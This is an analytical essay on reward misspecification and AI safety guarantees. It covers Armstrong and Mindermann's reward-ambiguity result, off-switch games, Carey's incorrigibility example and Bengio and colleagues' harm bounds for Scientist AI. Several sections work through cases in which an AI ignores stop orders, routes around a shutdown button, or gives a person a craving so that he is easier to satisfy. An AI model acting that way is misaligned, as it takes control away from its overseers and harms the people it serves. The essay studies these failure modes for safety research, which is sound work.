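Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour. The AI also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

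Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. One is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless. Another is that two rewards may lead to the same choices in one environment but different choices in another. Watching a rational person in more environments can resolve this second ambiguity, but watching the chess player in more tournaments would not resolve the ambiguity in that example.

When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. But a program that picks the highest-scoring move is no longer than one that picks the lowest, and "win" takes about as many bits to encode as "lose". The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the original. If one is four bits shorter, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes it 16 times as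 probable as the other, and no observation will change that ratio.

Some absurd pairs may be simpler still. In one, a woman wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, her only desire at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake. Either pair takes barely more room to write down than her behaviour does, and no pair can be much shorter, because running the pair has to produce the behaviour.

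Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would call reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to record which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to say how much of each price was due to the number. People's judgements about such things vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

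This last argument is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. A person's behaviour is complicated, so the shortest program that produces it could be a reasonable pair even if that pair is very complicated. But the reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the opposite of a reasonable pair is about as long as the pair itself, however long that is. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and find that these don't remove the problem.

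### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Nobody seriously believes that the chess player wants to lose. People judge each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will suffice. One candidate is that people usually do better by their own goals than someone trying to fail would, which rules out the reversed chess player.

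Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that even assuming a person has a utility function is a value judgement, so it moves the gap between facts and values without closing it. That may be right, but any helper has to make some judgement of this kind. The practical question is whether any set of assumptions is both true of people and strong enough to identify their goals.

In the canteen example, a woman takes cake on 60 per cent of days. She may slightly prefer cake and not care about shelves, or she may prefer apples by 1 unit while the shelf pulls her towards cake by 1.4 units. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, and neither makes her perverse. Observing her for more days in the same canteen won't show which is right.

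Moving the food would distinguish the cake-lover from the apple-lover. If the apples were at eye level, the cake-lover would still take cake on 60 per cent of days, whereas the apple-lover would take apples on about 92 per cent. So an AI could learn her tastes from two canteens if it assumed that shelf position affects both foods equally and that this effect is a bias. The reply works here, but only because the AI was told what counts as a bias. A woman who likes to take whatever is easiest to reach would behave the same way, and for her the item at eye level might be the better choice.

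*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in economics. A person's behaviour depends on her rewards, how much she discounts the future, and what she believes her actions will lead to, and many combinations of the three produce the same choices. One solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that her beliefs match the real probabilities, but that is a strong assumption. Another is to study cases where the reward is known. If a server in a game earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, researchers can infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices. This method doesn't work in an assistance game, because the AI doesn't know the reward.

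Encouragingly, the same work reports that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances hold even when several combinations fit the data. But predicting a person is easier than helping her, since both accounts of the chess player predict his moves perfectly and this doesn't settle how to help him.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even if the AI knows the discount factor, the transition dynamics and the Boltzmann-type rule by which a person plans, the person's behaviour identifies the reward only up to the state-score additions behind Skalse and Abate's result. These additions do no harm when the AI has the right discount factor and dynamics, and a further convention can pick out a single reward.

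However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability can be explained as Boltzmann-type planning for some reward. The method will therefore always produce a single, clear answer, even for people who don't choose that way at all, and the reward it infers for them may not be their real one.

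Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want to let him win. She wants the money if she called because her look at the cards made her think she would probably win, and she wants Bob to win if she called because his manner made her think she would probably lose. A readout of her reasoning would show which motive she had, but only to someone who already knew which signals in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

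Modest assumptions therefore deal with the possibility that people's preferences are the opposite of what their behavior suggests, which was never very plausible. They do less to show whether a particular choice reflects a taste or a bias, and an AI that serves people needs to tell the two apart whenever people make systematic mistakes.

The ambiguity is more dangerous if the AI can influence the person. Suppose an AI can get 10 units for a man by serving his present wishes, or it can give him a craving that is very easy to satisfy. The AI assigns a 1 per cent chance that his new behaviour would show what he really wants, in which case satisfying the craving is worth 500. Otherwise his old wishes still count, and the result is worth 8 by those wishes. The expected value of giving him the craving is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.9, which is more than 10, so the AI gives it to him. Armstrong and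 Mindermann see this as the darker side of Milli and colleagues' finding that a robot should sometimes disobey. They write that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from him.

### When the AI discounts a stop order

A wrong estimate of how often people make mistakes can make an AI stop deferring to them, even if it hasn't badly misread their goals.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, and the person, who knows which, tells the AI to stop. If she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule says that the probability that the action is good, given her order, is

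0.8 × 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

Proceeding is then worth 0.17 − 0.83, or about −0.65, and stopping is worth 0, so the AI should stop. But if the AI assumes that she errs 40 per cent of the time, it computes

0.8 × 0.40 ÷ (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60) ≈ 0.73

The AI now expects to gain about 0.45 by proceeding, so it ignores her. It does this even though its reward class and prior are correct and its only goal is her good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI ignores her if the error rate it assumes for her is higher than its prior probability that the action is bad, which here is 20 per cent. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will therefore ignore anyone it assumes to be wrong more than 1 per cent of the time.

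She could repeat the order. If the AI treats each new stop order as a fresh decision, each one divides the odds that the action is good by 1.5, so the AI would give way at the fourth. But it might instead treat the repeated orders as the same mistake. Repeating the order also helps only if the action takes a while and can be undone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated exchanges to future work.

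In the reverse error, the person gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, but the AI assumes 5 per cent and obeys. It gives up an average gain of 0.45 per stop order, compared with the average loss of 0.65 when it wrongly ignored her. Too much trust therefore loses less per stop order, but it loses more overall because an error-prone person gives stop orders on 44 per cent of occasions rather than 23. Averaged over all occasions, too much trust loses 0.20 and too little loses 0.15. The better argument for erring towards trust is that a disobedient AI may do irreversible harm, whereas an obedient one only misses out on a benefit.

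Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the general case, for any belief about the action's value and any pattern of errors. The value of announcing the action and waiting is

P(good) × P(she allows it, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it, if bad) × average loss

In the example, acting at once is worth 0.60. Waiting is worth 0.75 if she errs 5 per cent of the time and 0.40 if she errs 40 per cent of the time. An AI that assumes the higher rate will therefore act before she can object. Wängberg and colleagues also prove that someone who errs 40 per cent of the time is equivalent to someone who, with probability 0.4, rationally pursues the opposite of her own good, so an AI that overestimates her errors in effect treats her as a possible opponent.

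Milli and colleagues' Theorem 5 offers no protection here, because it covers an AI that uses maximum likelihood, and this one has a prior. Higher stakes make the AI more likely to defer. If a bad action were worth −3 instead of −1, the AI would ignore her only if it assumed an error rate above 43 per cent. But the AI will be cautious about a serious harm only if its reward function represents that harm as serious.

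### Carey's shutdown game

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the reward function itself is wrong. In its example, an AI can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50. Only the person knows which outcome the risky path will have. She recommends a path, and the AI assumes she errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

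There is a 10 per cent chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error that makes the AI value the risky path at 2 + 52θ. That value is either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the AI takes the risky path whatever the person orders and whatever it believes about θ. The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time. The risky path is then worth −50, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases add at most 1.9. The expected value is therefore negative whatever policy the person follows.

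Adding a stop button on the risky path doesn't help. Switching off is worth 0, and the faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on. It is uncertain about θ, as an assistance game requires, but it believes the action is good for either value, so the stop order can't change its decision.

Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person can now order the safe path, and order a shutdown if the AI reaches the button anyway. A working AI takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky path, reaches the button and shuts down for 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey offers this as an example of a policy that does better, without claiming it is the best.

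The error in Carey's game is in the reward function. The AI's model of the person is accurate, so the game is not evidence that a wrong model of her would do this much damage. It does show that the theorems about deference fail when the AI's posterior is wrong for any reason. Carey adds that an error in the prior would cause the same problem with trivial changes to the game. Carey invented the 10 per cent and the loss of 50 to show what can happen, so they are not evidence of how often it would.

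The hard-coded stop also fails if there is a path around the button. The faulty AI takes that path because it would have to obey at the button and can't rely on the person to let it continue. The designers could give the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then a working AI would also shut down and achieve nothing. Or they could give the AI the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing, a method known as utility indifference. In the simple version that Carey tests, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the AI's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain, for example because the AI can reuse the button's parts.

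Making the AI exactly indifferent leaves its choice undefined. If it let the person break every tie, it would defer to her whenever shutdown was possible, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey would prefer to give the AI a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and a slight incentive to keep that module. Carey considers such a system feasible but doesn't build one.

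### The kind of mistake people make

The stop-order example treats mistakes as random slips at a fixed rate. Real mistakes often have a pattern. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much it matters if the AI gets that pattern wrong. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the AI's answer.

A rational planner calculates the value of each situation from the immediate reward of the best action and the discounted value of what follows. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality. Some simulated people chose noisily, some overrated their control over chance events, some were too optimistic or pessimistic, and others looked only a few steps ahead. In 20 small random worlds, an AI watched each kind of person and computed an exact posterior over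 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues scored the AI by how much probability it gave to the true reward.

They compared an AI that had the correct human model with one that always assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The second AI did far worse, and in some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. The choice of model mattered much more than which irrationality the person had. They found the same pattern in a driving simulation.

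In the short-sighted example, a person is crossing a frozen lake with one reward at the top and another at the bottom, and she looks at most four steps ahead. She can see only the bottom reward from her starting point, so she goes there, however much better the top one is. An AI that assumes she is far-sighted and slightly noisy in her choices concludes that the top reward isn't much larger, because she would have gone there if it were. More walks from the same spot would only make the AI more confident, because she makes the same mistake each time.

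In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, the person's irrationality was a problem only when the AI had the wrong model of it. With the correct model, her short-sightedness can even help the AI learn her reward. A far-sighted driver behaved in much the same way under all four reward settings they tried, so the AI learned almost nothing from watching her. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Watching her removed about half of the AI's initial uncertainty, by their measure.

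The same experiments partly support the defenders of assistance. An AI that knew the type of irrationality but had its strength wrong often did much better than one that used the Boltzmann default. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than assuming none. This fits with Hong and colleagues' bounds, which guarantee accurate rewards only when the human model is close to the truth. But somebody still has to know that the person is short-sighted. Chan and colleagues note that when Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, their method had only a very limited advantage over the Boltzmann model. Shah's team blamed the brittleness of their neural network. Chan and colleagues measured only what the AI inferred, so their results bear on deference indirectly.

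### Options the person never considered

The AI can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught his eye. He never noticed a cheaper, larger bag that was also on sale. A robot that assumes he compared the two will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

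This kind of error can make the AI treat evidence of one preference as evidence of the opposite one. Suppose a woman has to cross a field of lava and knows of two routes, one with six squares of lava and one with eight. She takes the route with six. The AI doesn't know about the eight-square route, but it knows of two others, with two squares and none, and wrongly assumes that she knew of them too. It considers two possibilities, that each square of lava is worth −0.5 to her or that it is worth +0.5, and it uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If it knew her real options, her choice would multiply the odds that she dislikes lava by about 2.7. With the wrong options, her choice divides those odds by about 24, so the AI becomes fairly sure that she enjoys lava.

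Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grid worlds to test how often such errors matter. They measured regret, the reward that the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. Typically the error made no difference to the robot's behavior. If the person had the best option and the robot merely assumed extra ones, the error even helped slightly on average. But average regret was 2.06 when the person lacked the best option and also had options unknown to the robot, as in the lava example. The worst case reached 24.7. Regret from related kinds of error never exceeded 1.7. They therefore suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few. They drew the options at random, which they acknowledge is not a realistic picture of what people overlook.

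The advice can fail when a person orders the AI to stop. In the earlier example, the action is good with probability 0.8 and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. This time the AI has her error rate exactly right. It announces its plan and waits for an hour. She doesn't know that there is a stop button, so she does nothing. The AI assumes that she chose not to press it, which multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 19 and raises its confidence from 80 to about 99 per cent. Then she discovers the button and presses it. If the AI treats this as a separate decision, it divides the odds by 19, so its confidence only falls back to 80 per cent and it goes ahead with the plan. If it had known that her silence was not evidence about the plan, her order would have cut its confidence to 17 per cent, and it would have stopped.

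## The case that a broad hypothesis class and cautious bounds suffice

Scientist AI has no separate human model to get wrong, but it depends on having the true theory in its hypothesis class. Its designers therefore make the class broad enough that it should contain the truth, and they judge a risky action by the worst prediction of any plausible theory instead of the average prediction.

### A class with room for the truth

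In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain why a class with theories of any length should be broad enough. The theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code. By the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can, so the theories should be able to express every known scientific model. This argument supports but doesn't prove that the class contains a correct theory, which they still list as a requirement.

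A long theory starts with a tiny prior, but as with the coin, this only delays the learner's move to the truth. Suppose the true theory takes 40 more bits to write down than a false rival, which makes it about a trillion times less probable at the start. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of the true theory, the two are equally probable after 40 observations. Each extra bit halves the starting odds, and one more observation makes up for that, so the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the extra length.

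A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories. They also noted that researchers had so far tried amortized inference over theories only in narrow fields, where the theories were short.

### How the harm bound works

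Bengio and colleagues (2024) introduce the harm bound by imagining a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it instead acts on the highest risk estimate that any member gives, it never underestimates the risk, because that estimate is at least as high as the right member's.

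Real theories are not equally plausible, and a guardrail that listened to every absurd one would block everything. It needs a way to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one. The proof that it can do so begins with the posterior of the true theory, p, and its inverse, 1/p, which is large when the learner considers the truth improbable. After a new observation z, Bayes' rule gives

new value of 1/p = Σ P(j) × P_j(z) ÷ (p × P*(z))

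The sum covers every theory j in the class. P(j) is that theory's current posterior, P_j(z) is the probability of z under that theory, and P*(z) is the probability of z under the truth. The average new value is the sum over z of each new value times P*(z), so P*(z) cancels. Since each theory's probabilities for z add up to one, and so do the posteriors, the average is 1/p, the value before the observation, or lower if some theories give positive probability to observations that are impossible under the truth. So the inverse posterior of the truth does not rise in expectation.

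For example, suppose a valve sticks in half of all tests. The learner has two equally likely theories, the true one and a rival that says the valve sticks 80 per cent of the time. 1/p starts at 2. After one test, it rises to 2.6 if the valve sticks and falls to 1.4 if the valve works, so its average is still 2.

Data can count against the true hypothesis by chance, but a long run of such data is unlikely. By Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If a share that never gains value on average had more than a 5 per cent chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could buy it, wait for that rise, sell, and make a profit on average, which is impossible.

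Here the starting value is 1 divided by the prior of the truth. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior, however long the learner runs. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005.

The guardrail then sorts the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The combined posterior is at most one, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, that theory therefore stays in the plausible set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. With the numbers above, this requires α to be below about 0.00005.

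The harm bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the plausible set predicts. If the true theory is in the set, the bound cannot be lower than the true risk:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the plausible set

This holds for every action at every time, with a failure probability of δ for the whole run. It doesn't require independent observations, so it still applies if the world changes or the AI's actions affect what it sees next.

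The bound depends heavily on the choice of α. The three theories in the earlier guardrail example have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predict harm with probabilities of 1, 2 and 50 per cent respectively. With α below 0.00005, all three count as plausible and the bound is 50 per cent. With α at 0.2, the guardrail drops the third theory, because its posterior of 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the three posteriors' total of 1, and the bound falls to 2 per cent.

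Every step requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If its prior is zero, 1/p is infinite and the lower bound on its posterior, δ × 0, is also zero. No positive α is then small enough to keep the true theory in the set, so the guardrail outputs the worst prediction from a set of false theories, which may be far below the real risk. A small prior is much less serious, since the designer can choose a smaller α. But the right α depends on the prior of a theory that nobody has identified, so outside toy problems the designer has to guess it.

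### A simpler bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues offer a rule without α for observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as the bound. In the three-theory example, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the bound is again 50 per cent.

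The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory has the highest posterior of all. Call the chosen theory c, and write harm(c) and harm(truth) for the two predictions. Then

P(truth) × harm(c) ≥ P(c) × harm(c) ≥ P(truth) × harm(truth)

The left-hand inequality holds because the truth has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one holds because c has the largest product. Dividing by P(truth) shows that c predicts at least as much harm as the truth does.

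The proof doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a user can't tell from it whether they have enough yet. Suppose the true theory still has a posterior of only 0.001 and gives harm a probability of 90 per cent. The product of the two is 0.0009, so the guardrail would pick the theory with a product of 0.05 and report 50 per cent, which is too low.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a small gambling game. An agent has up to 25 turns to choose among ten arms. Every arm has ten features, each present or absent, which the agent can see. The agent can't see the list of ten weights, each 0 or 1, that determines which features pay. Each time the agent chooses an arm, its reward is the number of that arm's features with a weight of 1, plus random noise that averages zero. The agent treats each of the 1,024 possible lists of weights as a theory.

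If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this threshold at roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous.

Before each turn, a guardrail removes any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold. If it removes all ten, the episode ends. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

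| Guardrail | How it estimates the risk |
|---|---|
| Plausible set | Highest prediction among theories that pass the α test |
| Single theory | Prediction of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm |
| Average | Average prediction of all theories, weighted by posterior |
| Cheating | Prediction of the true theory, which it already knows |

The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions with a strict threshold but many with a threshold of 10 per cent. A 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion, so even perfect knowledge of the risk can't make up for a lax threshold. The average guardrail also prevented explosions when the threshold was strict, but it allowed many at higher thresholds and generally earned less than the cheating one.

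With α close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely refused an arm, and the agent often blew up. Taking these risks increased the agent's reward, until explosions came so early that they reduced it. With α close to 0, the guardrail refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the average guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The single-theory guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α, although it assumes independent data, which this game does not provide.

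This is a problem for the defence because the proof covers only very low values of α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The proof doesn't cover the settings that let the agent do its work, and at those settings the cautious bound showed no clear advantage over a plain average.

Another test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. Across all arms, it was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Its bound was high enough so often overall because it overestimated the risk of safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

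The experiment doesn't test misspecification. In every episode, the researchers drew the true weights from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered, so the correct theory was always in its hypothesis class. They could have tested misspecification by occasionally giving one feature a weight of 2, which no theory in the class allows.

### When a broad class makes the bound too cautious

The two defences also conflict. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and so has a prior of about 2^−1000. For the bound to hold with δ = 0.05, α must be below about 5 × 10^−303. Now suppose that adding the exception "but the next new action causes a disaster" to the true theory takes another 50 bits. The altered theory fits all past data as well as the true one, so its posterior is 2^−50, or about 10^−15, of the true theory's. That is still vastly larger than α, so the guardrail keeps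 the altered theory and blocks the action. It would block every other untried action for the same reason.

A larger α would remove such theories, but the guarantee would cover fewer truths. If the designer chose α = 10^−6, the guardrail would drop any exception that takes 20 bits or more to write down. But at δ = 0.05, the guarantee would cover only truths that take no more than about 15 bits.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may predict harm from a harmless action however much data the system has, and they list how to limit excessive caution as an open question. One approach they suggest is to have a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. If the mentor takes the new action and nothing bad happens, the altered theory has made a false prediction and the system stops considering it. This would help with routine actions, but a guardrail matters most for actions that nobody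 can safely try first.

### Replies for a class without the truth

Bengio and colleagues say that even if the true theory is missing from the hypothesis class, the theories closest to it can take its place in their convergence result, provided the data are independent.

The same replacement in the proof of the single-theory rule gives a weaker bound. If there is one closest theory, the rule's estimate of harm is eventually at least as high as that theory's. But the closest theory may still badly understate the probability of a rare disaster. The bound would then be reliable only if the class happened to include a theory that was accurate about both that disaster and ordinary events.

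The replacement doesn't rescue the plausible-set bound either. The bound's proof requires P*(z) to cancel, which happens only for the theory that generates the data. For the earlier learner with theories of 0.4 and 0.7 for a fair coin, the inverse posterior of the closest theory starts at 2 and rises to 2.125 on average after one flip. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply, so the proof doesn't rule out the guardrail dropping even the closest theory.

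The more ambitious reply is to drop the requirement that a hypothesis explain the whole world. A person who knows that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas can predict the harm from mixing them without a correct theory of the weather or the economy. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations like this one, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might not need a prior that gives weight to a correct model of the whole world.

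If this worked, it would be the best answer to misspecification, because a class could be wrong about almost everything and still be right about the bleach. But the existing proof doesn't directly apply to partial theories. Bayes' rule updates a theory by the probability it assigns to each observation, and a fact about bleach doesn't assign a probability to most of what the system observes. A bound for partial theories would need another way to decide which ones are plausible, and a way to ensure that the class includes the relevant one.

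The Explainer in the 2026 design works with fragments of theories. It proposes a few statements relevant to a question, and the system estimates how likely each is and uses them to improve its answer. But Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, and their framework still requires at least one complete and correct theory in the hypothesis class.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

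The harm bound applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, but the neural network trained to imitate it might learn to underestimate harm in exactly the pattern that would let a dangerous plan through. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that training is very unlikely to produce such a network.

Their Predictor learns from data that separate facts from claims. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data include the fact that the website made this claim, and the Predictor separately estimates the probability that the claim is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior given these data. A guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm with and without the release of an answer, and the system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds too much. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), so an increase in p from 1 to 2 per cent adds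 about 0.7.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit over the whole deployment. The safety theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the target. It then uses two numbers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. At every step of training,

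probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The two-line proof is that the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average across all bands is too. If R is one in a billion and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C could be a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The bound is therefore useful only if C and R are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Adversarial testing could show that R is larger than expected, but failing to find dangerous Predictors would not prove that it is small.

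They argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to slowly damage 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

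Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence the figure means little. If a Predictor wrongly believes that flattery is harmless, this one belief could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous Predictors might be nearer to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in an appendix, where they say dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

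### Consequence invariance

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data. It may learn to predict the consequences of its own answers, but those consequences never feed back into the same training run. Training therefore does not directly favour the rare Predictors that cause harm, though it could favour them by accident if they share a feature that training does favour.

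Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea as a condition called consequence invariance. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if swapping possible futures, without changing the past or any prior probabilities, leaves its answers to the correspondingly swapped questions the same.

One of their examples shows what this prevents. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor announces the probability of a move up, and if the announced probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the true probability. Requiring only accuracy would therefore not stop the Predictor from steering the number. If it preferred the number to be 10, it could announce 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

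The prior favours neither up nor down, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two directions as mirror images. If it announces 0.75 at 5, it must announce 0.25 at −5, and at 0 it must announce 0.5. It can't push the number upwards from both 5 and −5, so it can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

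Their condition applies to training as a whole, not to every network along the way, because an untrained network makes lopsided errors at random. They admit that the requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they have not fully worked out how it relates to the simpler rule that training should not reward consequences.

### Does the safety theorem need the truth in the class?

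Neither the theorem nor the proof that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant needs a realizable class, meaning one that contains a true theory. The theorem's proof requires only that C be finite and that training never produce a Predictor of a kind that was impossible at the start. The exact posterior is consequence-invariant because the swaps leave the prior and the past data unchanged, so they also leave the posterior unchanged.

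This gives the defenders an advantage. A misspecified posterior may be badly wrong, but it has no preference about the results of its errors. The errors of an honest but mistaken Predictor need not form a plan, although another agent might search for and exploit them.

But the theorem doesn't show that such a Predictor is safe, because it measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities. Suppose every theory in the class predicts that a deadly new chemical is harmless. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will approve the chemical, yet the theorem doesn't count this Predictor as dangerous, because the expected harm under the posterior is zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and that whether it captures the relevant hazards is a separate question.

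The design also requires that the exact posterior, when used behind the guardrail, keep the total added risk within the limit. Checking one answer at a time doesn't ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects add up, the probability could rise from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say designers must check or assume this condition for each deployment.

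### What if the inference is only approximate?

Even if the hypothesis class contains the truth, the network's answers will differ from the exact posterior. The safety theorem partly covers this error because it applies at every step of training, including early steps when the network is still inaccurate. But it covers only harms that require coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

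For general accuracy, they assume the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it will face. A designer can then add a safety margin. Suppose the estimates are within one percentage point of the posterior on 99.9 per cent of questions, and the guardrail should block any action whose posterior probability of harm is above 5 per cent. It should then allow an action only if its estimate is below 4 per cent. When the possible error is large, the system should decline to answer.

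The margin gives no protection on the remaining 0.1 per cent of questions, or 1,000 in every million. Overconfident answers should become rarer with more training, but Bengio and colleagues accept that some may remain after any finite amount. They leave measuring the size of the error to future work, and suggest that a separate estimator could eventually adjust the guardrail's threshold.

The harm bound from 2024 is harder to approximate than an average because the guardrail has to find the most pessimistic theory in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior, but they hope amortized inference can help search it. If the search misses some theories, the highest prediction of harm it finds may be too low but never too high, so a designer who relied on the bound would need a margin for the missed theories.

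## The case that the truth lies outside any usable hypothesis class

Critics argue that a learner can't reach the exact truth, however many theories it considers, because it has to be able to use those theories and is itself part of the world they describe. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, expect a class that allows theories of any length to include the truth.

### A learner inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two imaginary learners. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and none of those games contains him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, which would also have to include her in full detail.

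Much of the theory of ideal Bayesian learners describes agents like Alexei, who is outside the environment he models. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment. But AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments contains it. A deployed Scientist AI would be like Emmy, who is part of the world she models, even though it only makes predictions.

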